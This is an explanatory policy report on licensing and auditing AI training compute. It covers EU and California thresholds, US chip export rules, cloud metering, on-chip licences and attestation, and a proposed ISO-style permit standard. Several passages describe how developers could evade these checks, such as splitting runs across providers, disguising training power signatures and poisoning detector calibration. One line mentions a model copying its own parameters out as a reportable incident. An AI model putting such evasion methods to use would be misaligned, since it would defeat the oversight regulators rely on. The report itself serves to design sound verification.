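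The allowed error also matters more for a permit than for a threshold. The European Commission accepts any method that the developer judges accurate to within 30%, which is good enough for deciding whether a model trained with about $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP is above $10^{25}$. But a permit holder would probably plan to use nearly its whole allowance. Under the strict rule described earlier, $C(1+u) \le L$ (where $L$ is the limit), a developer with a limit of $10^{26}$ FLOP and an uncertainty of 30% would have to stop at a reading of about $7.7 \times 10^{25}$.

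### Thresholds in current law

The EU and California already use training compute to decide which models need extra safeguards.

| Rule | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines | More than $10^{23}$ FLOP, for a model that generates language, or images or video from text | The model probably counts as general-purpose, which brings documentation and copyright duties |
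| EU AI Act | More than $10^{25}$ FLOP | The law presumes systemic risk, and the developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattacks |
| California's SB 53 | More than $10^{26}$ operations | The model can count as a frontier model, which brings transparency duties |

None of these is a permit threshold, because developers do not need approval before training. The EU thresholds have exceptions. A speech-transcription model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP is not general-purpose if it can do nothing else, and the Commission can designate a model below $10^{25}$ as a systemic risk. A consultation draft set the lowest threshold at $10^{22}$, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

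California's law, signed in September 2025, counts both integer and floating-point operations. It also counts the compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A model could therefore cross the threshold after its first release. Larkfield's model exceeds the EU's systemic-risk threshold on all three counts in the earlier table, but exceeds California's on only two.

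A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, added reporting duties for cloud companies with clusters capable of more than $10^{20}$ operations per second. Such a cluster could perform $10^{26}$ FLOP in 29 days at 40% utilisation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU and US thresholds rely on figures that developers report themselves. Neither the EU nor the US has set up an independent technical way to verify these figures, such as meters on chips.

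The main change in 2026 was that the EU's rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026), and the Commission can now fine developers. It can also change the $10^{25}$ threshold without a new law. Reviewing the threshold was among its priorities for the year (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). But it postponed work on the criteria for designating other models as systemic risks, according to an internal document cited in Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026).

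By April, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to exceed the threshold in the following months. When the EU amended the AI Act in July, it gave the Commission several new powers to adjust the rules, but none of those listed in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) concerns compute.

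Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to $10^{26}$ so that regulators could focus on the most advanced models. They found it very hard to predict how many models would exceed $10^{25}$. Their projections for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models.

### Is compute still a good proxy?

Regulators care about what a model can do, and compute is becoming a less reliable measure of that because better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less compute. In one study that Erben and colleagues cite, researchers fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on synthetic mathematics problems. Its score on a standard test rose from 45% to 68%, and the fine-tuning used about 2% as much compute as the original training. Models had previously needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80%. However, the gains were on one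 narrow test, and small models still seem to reason less flexibly across subjects.

It is hard to estimate the overall rate of efficiency progress reliably, because experiments at the scale of the largest models are extremely expensive. Training compute grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. Erben and colleagues think efficiency has improved more slowly than that, but they stress the uncertainty. Even a modest rate would matter. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years a limit of $10^{26}$ FLOP would allow a model as capable as one that now needs $8 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP.

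Developers also use compute when they run models. Larkfield's model needs about $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP to write 1,000 tokens. If it reasons for a million tokens before answering, it uses a thousand times as much and may solve much harder problems. This compute does not add to the model's training total, so a training permit would not cover it.

Defenders of compute thresholds usually reply that compute only has to work as a first filter before there is a model to test, and that outsiders can check it without seeing the model's design. Erben and colleagues would use compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for regulators to examine more closely. This is a good defence of a threshold that triggers an examination, but a weaker defence of a fixed limit meant to prevent dangerous abilities.

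The disagreement is partly about what the threshold is for. Regulators would have to keep raising it as training runs grew if they wanted it to identify only the most advanced models. But they would have to lower it as algorithms improved if they wanted it to catch every model above a certain level of ability, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes for long.

Capability tests could help regulators decide when to lower the compute threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide system that could pause large training runs, with compute as the main trigger because tests for dangerous abilities can miss risks that nobody has thought of. If a new model matched earlier models' results on a broad set of tests with less compute, an expert panel could reduce the threshold. For example, if $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP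 now achieved what had taken $10^{26}$, the panel might halve the threshold. The proposal includes a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

Governments could instead regulate the developer as a whole. California does this to a small extent, since an amendment to SB 53 gave lighter reporting duties to developers that make less than $500 million, according to the California State Assembly. A broader rule might limit the total compute that a developer uses for research and training in a year. Larkfield's 20,000 chips could perform about $2.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation.

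A limit on the whole company would avoid most arguments about abandoned runs, synthetic data and distillation, because everything would count towards the same allowance. It would also suit developers that update their models continually and whose training runs have no clear beginning or end. But somebody would still have to separate research from serving customers, which often uses the same chips. A developer could also set up subsidiaries with their own allowances, so lawmakers would have to define which companies count as one.

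## How a compute permit could be issued and enforced

Once an authority has decided how to count compute, it needs a way to grant permits and stop developers who exceed them. Governments already license chip exports through paperwork, and cloud companies could do much of the compliance checking with their billing records. Chips that enforce a permit by themselves exist mostly as designs.

### Export licences

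A US export licence for advanced AI chips is the closest thing to a compute permit in force today. The exporter tells the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, what it wants to ship, to whom and for what use. Officials then refuse the licence or grant it, often with conditions.

In January 2026 BIS began to review applications for licences to send chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the conditions include proof that US supply is sufficient, independent testing in the United States, identity checks on customers and safeguards against remote access.

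For years, BIS required licenses to ship chips but not to rent them out. It decided in 2009 that providing cloud computing power was outside the export rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent the same chip in another country.

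The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed this gap on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered, or has a parent company headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use, are exempt.

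"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For Nvidia's H100 this is about 1,000 × 16, or 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to

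$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{16{,}000} = 750 \text{ chips}.$$

At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s could perform about $9.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in a year, just under the EU's systemic-risk threshold of $10^{25}$. But TPP measures computing speed, not total computation, so a customer that rented 700 H100s for three years would stay below the TPP limit and could perform about $2.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

The licence requirement also depends on what the exporter knows at the time of the transaction. Exporters and data centres have to investigate who owns their customers, but a customer can hide its owners. If a data centre later starts serving a restricted company, its operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already serving one have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

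That threat only works on an operator that wants more chips, because BIS cannot switch off the chips an operator already has. In June 2026, BIS issued guidance telling "bona fide" data-centre operators that the guidance did not require them to stop using their existing chips. Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that BIS did not define "bona fide". BIS can also put pressure on governments, and says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion or tighten their access to chips.

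An export licence differs greatly from a permit to train a model. BIS now requires a licence to ship chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts chips for companies with US headquarters if the exporter files certain reports. An American developer could therefore train a model of any size in Malaysia without BIS approving the run.

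### Checks by cloud providers and data centres

A data-centre operator can intervene during training. Suppose that Larkfield, the fictitious developer, has a permit for $10^{26}$ FLOP and wants to rent 20,000 chips. The process could work like this:

1. Larkfield gives the operator its permit number, the names of its owners and the purpose of the run.
2. The operator verifies Larkfield's identity and checks the permit with the authority.
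3. It provides the chips and records how many hours each one runs.
4. It warns Larkfield and the authority when the run reaches 50%, 80% and 95% of the limit.
5. At 100% it suspends access, unless the authority has extended the permit, and sends a final report.

Ansari, who reviewed 20 ways of governing AI hardware, says cloud companies already collect most of this information for billing and fraud detection. They could send the warnings without looking at a customer's data or code. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, called for cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities, but nobody tested how accurate the companies' reports would be if customers tried to deceive them.

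Operators can measure chip-hours more easily than FLOP. At 40% utilisation, Larkfield would reach its limit after about 69 million chip-hours. An operator that cautiously assumed 60% would cut Larkfield off after 46 million, with a third of its allowance unused. To apply the FLOP limit accurately, the operator would need utilisation figures from the chips. Alternatively, the authority could issue permits in chip-hours for a named type of chip. These would be easier to enforce, though an efficient developer would get more training out of the same permit.

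Some customers will not declare their training runs. Researchers have built software that recognises AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, and it was right 95% of the time across ten types of model. Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 large jobs, of which 100 are undeclared training runs, and the software is 95% accurate for both kinds of job. It would flag 95 of the training runs, but it would also wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900 jobs. A flag would therefore justify questioning the customer, but not cutting off their access. Nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who disguise their work.

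A customer can also split a run between providers. In theory, a developer could have disguised the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took $5.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, as 58 separate jobs of $10^{22}$. A shared register would help, because every provider could deduct from the same balance. But it would only cover customers who give their permit number and providers in participating countries. Splitting work between distant sites is also getting easier. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, although it is unclear whether this method can scale to the largest runs.

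Perhaps the biggest weakness is that some of the largest developers, such as Google, own their data centres and would be checking themselves. An authority would have to license the site itself and send inspectors, which Ansari considers feasible now. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests adding tamper-detecting power meters and network monitors to existing equipment. These would work with older chips and could show that a site was running at full power when its owner had declared it idle, but not what the chips were calculating.

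### Licences that the chip checks

Offline licensing would put the check inside the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that work at full speed only while they have a valid digital licence, which is a small signed file. The operator can deliver this file to the chip without connecting the chip to the internet.

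1. The manufacturer gives each chip a permanent identity number. It also stores the authority's public key, which the chip uses to check signatures, in memory that the owner cannot change.
2. The authority signs a licence that contains the chip's identity number, a serial number, a usage limit and, if it wants one, an expiry date.
3. Before continuing to work, the chip checks the signature and its own identity number. It also checks that the serial number is higher than that of the last licence it accepted, so the owner cannot use a licence twice.
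4. A protected counter deducts the chip's work from the limit.
5. The operator asks for a new licence before the old one runs out, and the authority decides whether to issue it.
6. If the chip has no valid licence, it stops or slows down. One design would reduce it to 1% of its normal performance.

An expiry date is harder to enforce than a usage limit because the chip needs a clock that its owner cannot turn back and that keeps running when the power is off. Without one, a smuggler could store a chip for a year and then use the time left on its licence.

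The counter could track operations, energy, data transfers or clock cycles (the regular ticks that pace a chip's work). Clock cycles are relatively easy to count securely, but they pass at the same rate whether the chip is calculating or waiting for data. A licence measured in clock cycles therefore has the same utilisation problem as one measured in chip-hours.

If the counters are accurate, the authority can enforce a permit for a whole training run by limiting the licences it issues. If $a_i$ is the total allowance it gives to chip $i$, the run stays within the limit $L$ as long as

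$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \le L.$$

Each of Larkfield's 20,000 chips would need a weekly licence for about $2.4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. A 21-week run would take 420,000 licences, so the authority would have to issue them automatically. If a chip failed partway through a week, Larkfield would want the rest of that week's allowance for a replacement, and the authority would need evidence that the broken chip could never run again.

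Companies already use parts of this system. Many computers start only with firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and Intel sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors. Permit chips would need much stronger protection, because a developer who evaded a compute permit might gain a model worth billions, far more than the free features a customer gets by cheating Intel.

Ansari compares three ways to build the licence check.

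| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt the performance counters already on chips such as the H100 | Cheapest | Engineers designed the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them |
| Spread thousands of small licence-checking circuits across the chip | An owner would have to defeat many circuits | The circuits have no single protective barrier |
| Add one security processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure | Easier to protect | A single point of failure, with an unknown effect on speed |

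Ten thousand of the small circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100, but Ansari doubts that circuits this small would have room for protection against tampering. He suggests adapting the existing counters for domestic rules, where providers cooperate, and using the enclosed processor for rules between countries.

### Attestation of workloads

A licence counter cannot show whether a chip is being used to train a model or to answer customers' questions. To find out, the authority would need attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about the software it is running.

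A chip that supports attestation leaves the factory with a secret key. When it starts, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware, then records cryptographic fingerprints of the software it loads. An inspector sends it a random number, and the chip signs a statement containing the number and the fingerprints. The inspector checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with an approved list. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old statement.

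The result shows which program ran, but the inspector still needs to know what the program does. Larkfield's engineers might change their training code every day, and each change would produce a new fingerprint. It would be more practical to approve a small metering program that runs underneath the training code and rarely changes.

Nvidia's H100 can already produce such statements, but its security features do not protect it from physical attack by its owner. Ansari also reports, citing a 2024 paper, that confidential computing on Nvidia's chips did not yet cover jobs that use several chips, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of chips would.

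Another method is to check the training itself. Larkfield would save copies of the model at intervals and record which data it used between them. An inspector would then rerun a few segments and compare the results with the saved copies. If Larkfield divided the run into 1,000 segments and falsified 100 of them, rerunning 30 at random would find at least one false segment about 96% of the time. This would use 3% of the original compute, or $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for a run that used the whole permit. The inspector would need the model and the data, so researchers have proposed rerunning the segments on a neutral cluster that both sides trust.

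Rerunning segments can confirm that Larkfield carried out the run it declared. To rule out undeclared runs, the inspector would also have to account for what the rest of Larkfield's chips were doing.

### Location verification

Location checks are simpler. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Since no signal can travel faster than light, a reply after $t$ seconds means that the chip is no further away than

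$$d_{\max} = \frac{c\,t}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km. If the server is in Singapore, this rules out mainland China.

A slow reply shows very little about where a chip is, because network traffic is often delayed or sent by indirect routes. The authority could then treat the location as unknown and ask for an inspection. Using several servers can narrow down the area, but an owner could fool them all by extracting the chip's secret key and using it in another device. Chips in data centres that stay off the internet for security could not reply at all.

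Ansari cites a study estimating that several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The servers would be a cheap way to detect smuggling, but they would not detect remote access. A Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia that passes every location check, so enforcement would need both location checks and customer checks.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's position

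The US Congress may soon require location checks. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, originally planned legislation covering both tracking and a mechanism to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is milder. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft that excluded consumer hardware, prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, and left performance throttling for a later study.

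A House committee passed a version in March 2026 that would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, using techniques already feasible when the act becomes law. That wording seems to exclude offline licensing for now. The mechanism could be facility inspections, company attestations (declarations by the company, not signed statements from chips) or location signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

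In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, not random ones, so an owner might move chips before the inspectors arrive. Rehman is not a lawyer, but the objection is sound. The Commerce Department could address it by inspecting at short notice.

By 8 December 2026, the House had included the act in its annual defence bill and Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report.

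The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Foster says Nvidia representatives told him, though never in writing, that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says prototypes already work on H100 chips.

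Nvidia already sells a similar tool, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025. The tool lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. A voluntary tool would probably do little on its own, because a smuggler would not turn it on.

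Nvidia is much more hostile to remote shutdown. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company says its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and notes that they are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar. These uses are a good argument against a switch on every chip, but a weaker one against licences only for the chips in large AI data centres.

### How mature the technology is

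O'Gara and colleagues based their 2025 report on a workshop with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy, and concluded that most of these mechanisms needed more research. Ansari's April 2026 ratings are more specific.

| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Export controls, cloud records, cutting off cloud customers, physical inspection |
| Near-term: needs engineering but no basic research | Customer identity checks, chip registers, location checks by software |
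| Needs research and development | FLOP meters on chips, attestation of training runs, reruns of training, off switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties have signed |

These ratings come from published papers, not from tests of the equipment. Where papers disagreed, Ansari used the more cautious rating.

He also cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, which would then take another 4 years to spread widely enough to matter. This is a judgement by Aarne and colleagues, who wrote a 2024 policy report on secure chips, and nobody has built a working prototype of a governance-grade FLOP meter that could confirm it. If development began in January 2027, widespread use would come between mid-2032 and early 2035. AI tools might shorten the design work, but factories would still have to make the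 chips and data centres would have to replace their old ones.

Older chips would remain outside the system. If the world's stock of AI compute doubled every year and every new chip had a licence check, older chips would provide at most one-sixteenth of the total after four years. An owner who collected enough of them could still have the compute for a very large training run. A register of older chips would therefore be useful long before chips with licence checks were ready.

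Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that a worldwide pause on large training runs would need hardware limits, tracking and legal controls, and would probably collapse if any one of them were missing. That may be true between rivals, but a government that licenses only developers on its own territory would not need all three.

### Existing ISO/IEC standards that could help

Chip designers would not have to start from nothing, because three ISO/IEC standards already cover much of the security engineering.

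**ISO/IEC 11889** specifies the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in most modern PCs. A TPM holds secret keys, has counters that only go up, and keeps a record of what the computer loads when it starts. The computer cannot overwrite this record. It can only combine the old value $R$ with a new measurement $m$ using a hash function $H$, which produces a fingerprint:

$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m).$$

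Changing any program in the sequence changes the final value, which the TPM can sign and send to an inspector. A licensing system could use the same methods for device identity, serial numbers and attestation. But a TPM sits beside the main processor and cannot count the operations an AI chip performs, so the manufacturer would have to build equivalent functions into the chip.

The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, wrote the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) specification and submitted it through JTC 1's former procedure for outside documents. ISO/IEC published one version in 2009 and a redesigned one in 2015. Chip makers and cloud companies could write a format for compute licences and submit it for adoption in the same way. But companies were already selling TPMs when national bodies voted, and nobody sells a chip that enforces compute permits.

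ISO/IEC 15408, the Common Criteria, sets out how to define and evaluate a product's security. Regulators or buyers can write a "protection profile", which lists the threats and security requirements for a type of product, and a laboratory then evaluates individual products against it. Profiles for network equipment often assume the equipment sits in a locked room run by trustworthy people. A profile for permit chips would have to treat the owner of the room as a possible attacker. Bank cards are a better model because their designers assume the cardholder may try to break the card.

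**ISO/IEC 19790**, the standard for cryptographic modules, has four security levels.

| Level | Physical protection, in simplified form |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | Visible signs of tampering |
| 3 | Keys erased if someone opens a cover |
| 4 | Intrusion detected from any direction, with protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

Permit chips may not need the highest level. Ansari argues that tampering only has to be expensive for companies and detectable when a government does it. Even a government would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one, and inspectors who examined a random sample would have a good chance of finding a large operation. He worries more about someone adding a weakness during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip. A laboratory that tests a few finished chips could easily miss such a weakness.

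### Why signature algorithms must be replaceable

Offline licensing is secure only if signatures cannot be forged. Anyone who could forge the authority's signature could issue themselves unlimited licences, and anyone who could forge a chip's signature could send false attestations.

No signature method is certain to stay secure. Ansari lists quantum computers among the long-term threats to off switches on chips. A powerful enough quantum computer could forge elliptic-curve signatures, which many devices use today. In 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, published its first post-quantum standards, meant to resist such computers.

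The most detailed design for small licence-checking circuits uses elliptic-curve signatures and builds the public key permanently into the chip. If someone learned to forge these signatures, an authority could not repair chips of this design and would have to replace them. A chip designed in 2027 might still be in use in the mid-2030s, and nobody can promise that elliptic-curve signatures will be secure until then.

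A standard should therefore require several things:

- Each licence identifies the algorithm that signed it.
- The chip can install a new algorithm.
- An update carries two signatures based on different kinds of mathematics, so that breaking one is not enough to forge it.
- The chip refuses to return to an algorithm that the authority has withdrawn.

The TPM changed in a similar way. The 2009 version relied on particular algorithms, including a hash function that researchers later broke, while the 2015 version lets manufacturers choose from a list that can grow.

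Replaceable algorithms need more space. A typical elliptic-curve signature is 64 bytes long, while the smallest version of ML-DSA, one of the post-quantum standards, produces signatures of 2,420 bytes. The need for space favours a single security processor over thousands of tiny circuits. Updates also carry a risk, because whoever controls them could change the rules the chip enforces.

### Abuse, mistakes and trust

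A government that controlled the signing key could cut off a critic at home or a competitor of a company it favoured, as well as a rival country. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which advocates often cite as a model, inspects nuclear sites but cannot switch them off.

Sharing the key, as suggested earlier, would reduce this risk, but how well it works depends on how many governments must sign. Suppose five governments each hold a part, and each is unable to sign 5% of the time, independently of the others. If all five must sign, licences are unavailable about 23% of the time. If any three are enough, this falls to about 0.1%, and licences can still be issued when one government refuses to sign or loses its part of the key. But three allies could still outvote the other two, and in a political crisis several governments might refuse to sign at the same time.

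A chip can also be shut down wrongly by accident, for example if a licence server fails or someone enters the wrong identity number. Longer licences give the authority more time to fix mistakes, but they give a smuggler more time to use a stolen chip. A reasonable compromise would be monthly licences with a grace period, a warning before the chip slows down, and enough time to save the model. Developers should also be able to appeal to someone other than the official who refused the renewal.

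Surveillance is easier to limit, because an authority needs the total compute, the permit number and perhaps the location, but not the model, the data or the customers' names. Operators could keep the detailed records and show them only to an inspector with a legal reason to ask. Even totals can reveal when a developer is preparing a new model, so the authority would have to protect them and delay publishing them.

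Trust in suppliers would be harder to restore. In 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking functions in its H20 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. If US law required location checks, Chinese buyers would have a stronger reason to choose domestic chips, which a US authority could not license.

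Manufacturers could publish the design of the security processor, and several projects already develop open designs for similar components. Foreign experts could then look for hidden functions. They would still have to take apart randomly chosen chips to confirm that the factory had built the published design.

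## What a standard on permits and audit would have to specify

Chips that enforce permits are unlikely to be widespread before the 2030s, so a standard on permits and audit would have to work at first with signed documents, ordinary meters and human inspectors, and accept better evidence later. No committee has drafted such a standard. The design below is original but borrows from existing ISO/IEC standards, EU guidance and published proposals for verifying agreements on AI. Its numbers are illustrative.

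### Scope and roles

The standard would apply to any training run for which an authority requires a permit. The issuer grants the permit, the holder trains the model, the operator runs the data centre and the assessor checks the result. A developer that owns its data centre is both holder and operator, so the assessor cannot compare the developer's records with a second company's.

The standard also has to define what the assessor checks. The 2024 draft of ISO/IEC 42007 repeats a general definition that allows the object of conformity assessment to be a claim. A claim is probably the best choice for a permit, for example "this run used no more than $10^{26}$ FLOP at this site between these dates". An assessor can check that without judging the whole company or the finished model. Bodies that verify greenhouse gas claims under ISO 14065 do similar work, because a company's emissions are also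 a total calculated from meter readings and conversion factors.

Arms control inspectors check both correctness (whether known equipment is doing what its owner declared) and completeness (whether they know about all the equipment). *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) applies this distinction to AI chips and looks for undeclared ones by accounting for electricity across a national grid. A permit audit at a named data centre cannot find undeclared chips elsewhere, so the standard's scope should state that a conforming run at one site is no evidence about undeclared sites.

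### The permit

The example is a permit for Larkfield, the fictitious developer.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Permit number | A unique number from a shared register |
| Issuer | The national AI authority |
| Holder | Larkfield and its parent company |
| Site | One named data centre and its operator |
| Hardware | 20,000 chips of a named type, with serial numbers |
| Compute limit | $10^{26}$ FLOP |
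| Counting rule | Every operation the chips perform, including recomputation |
| Evidence | Level 3 of the four levels described below |
| Purpose | Training one coding model, plus the compute total of any earlier model it builds on |
| Validity | 1 March to 30 November 2027 |
| Conditions | Tests for dangerous abilities before release |
| Signature | The issuer's digital signature and the name of its algorithm |

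The serial numbers would be more useful with a register of who owns which chips. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) recommended exploring such a register. The field for earlier models closes a loophole that Ansari describes, in which a developer trains a small model below a threshold and then enlarges it.

A data-centre operator can check a permit automatically if it is signed and machine-readable. Wasi and colleagues, who propose similar records for AI risks, point out that a signature proves only that nobody has altered the values since signing. Larkfield could therefore sign a false total, and the signature would still be valid.

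### The clauses

| Clause | Main requirement | Existing ISO/IEC text | Can anyone verify it today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and roles | Name the four parties and the claim | Part: general vocabulary in ISO/IEC 17000 and 22989 | Yes |
| Permit fields | Complete and sign every field | Gap, except for the signature | Yes for the signature; the rest needs inspection |
| Counting rule | State which operations count and the permitted uncertainty | Gap | Partly |
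| Evidence before issue | Submit a compute estimate, a chip list and an impact assessment | Part: ISO/IEC 42001 and 42005 | Yes for the documents, not for the forecast |
| Monitoring | Record compute, chip-hours and power every day | Part: the final draft on logging by AI systems | Yes for chip-hours and power, partly for compute |
| Changes and overruns | Get approval before changing the site, purpose or limit; save the model and stop at the limit | Gap | Partly |
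| Suspension and revocation | Give reasons, and decide within days | Part: ISO/IEC 17021-1, for certificates | Yes for rented chips; other sites need inspection |
| Appeal | Use reviewers who had no part in the decision | Part: ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Yes |
| Records | Keep logs and saved copies of the model for five years | Part: ISO/IEC 42001's rules on documents | Yes |
| Incident reports | Report overruns, broken seals and altered logs within 72 hours | Part: the new project on incident data | Only for incidents that somebody notices |
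| Trade secrets | Keep detailed records on site and send out only totals | Part: ISO/IEC 42006's clause on access to documents | Partly |
| Audit | Compare independent records and test samples | Part: ISO/IEC 17067 and 42006 | Partly |

Some of these clauses can borrow from current EU practice. The European Commission expects developers to document the method, assumptions and uncertainties behind a compute estimate. If the number of chips changes during a run, developers can calculate the compute for each period separately and add the results. A permit standard could allow the same method, so that developers could replace broken chips by adding a line to the record, without needing a new permit. The Commission also treats serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable incidents, including a model copying its own parameters out of the company's systems.

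Before granting Larkfield's permit, the issuer should work out how much computation the hardware could perform in the time allowed. At 40% utilisation, 20,000 chips could perform about $1.9 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in nine months, nearly twice the limit. The issuer could shorten the permit, list fewer chips or require close monitoring.

The rules for suspending certificates need more changes. A certification body can suspend a certificate for six months while the company carries on working, but suspending Larkfield's permit would idle its chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost almost $1 million a day. The issuer should therefore have to confirm or lift a suspension within a few days, and hear an appeal almost as quickly. If the issuer revokes the permit, the standard could require Larkfield to seal the partly trained model, but only a law could make Larkfield delete it.

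### The hardest gaps

A standard would have to specify how to convert physical records into operations, because the permit limits FLOP but job records and power meters show only chip-hours and energy. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a chip's utilisation can range from below 1% to about 90%. The energy it needs per operation also varies with the number format, memory use, clock speed and temperature.

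*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) studied servers with eight H100 chips each. Even demanding training used no more than 76% of the manufacturer's rated power on average. Predictions of energy use based on the number of operations had an average error of 11.4%, compared with 27–37% for predictions based on rated power. An inspector would instead have to estimate the number of operations from energy use, and might not know exactly what the servers were running.

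**Showing that the chips did nothing else.** Larkfield might declare that it is using some chips to answer customers' questions, but secretly use them to train a model. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a way to detect this with a current probe on the power cable of one Nvidia H200. The detection software learned only from recordings of permitted work, when the chip was idling or running a model. It flagged at least 99.9% of five-second periods of training and caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, with a typical delay of three seconds.

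The operator could defeat the check by interfering with those recordings. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the half-hour of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the software missed one type of hidden training completely. It still flagged undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it with undisguised training would have thought it was working. The standard would have to require inspectors to control the chip while they make the recordings.

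The test also produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if that rate held, 20,000 chips would produce about 2,300 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for many chips raising alarms at the same time.

A single meter for a whole data centre would be simpler. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the regular rise and fall in power, about once a second, as chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. In simulations, a meter that took two readings a second detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise hid up to 73% of five-minute periods, but a full day of monitoring still caught 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale experiments, this disguise also increased the compute needed to get the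 same result by 93–267%.

Larkfield is allowed to train on its 20,000 chips, so detecting training there doesn't show whether it complied with its permit. The assessor mainly needs to know how much training took place and whether it all belonged to the declared run, and neither method can establish this.

**Protecting secrets during audits.** Baker and colleagues propose that the neutral cluster for reruns, described earlier, report only whether a test passed. Inspectors would read the meters' logs on site under supervision, as nuclear inspectors do. The data-centre owner could open a random sample of the meters to check for hidden functions. The meter arrangements could work now, but nobody has tested a neutral cluster on a frontier training run.

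### How the audit would work

The assessor would compare records that different people control.

| Record | Who controls it | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training log | Holder | Tokens processed, settings and saved copies of the model | The holder can leave work out |
| Job and billing records | Operator | Chip-hours for each job | They do not show utilisation |
| Sealed power meters | Assessor | Energy used by each server | Converting energy into operations is uncertain |
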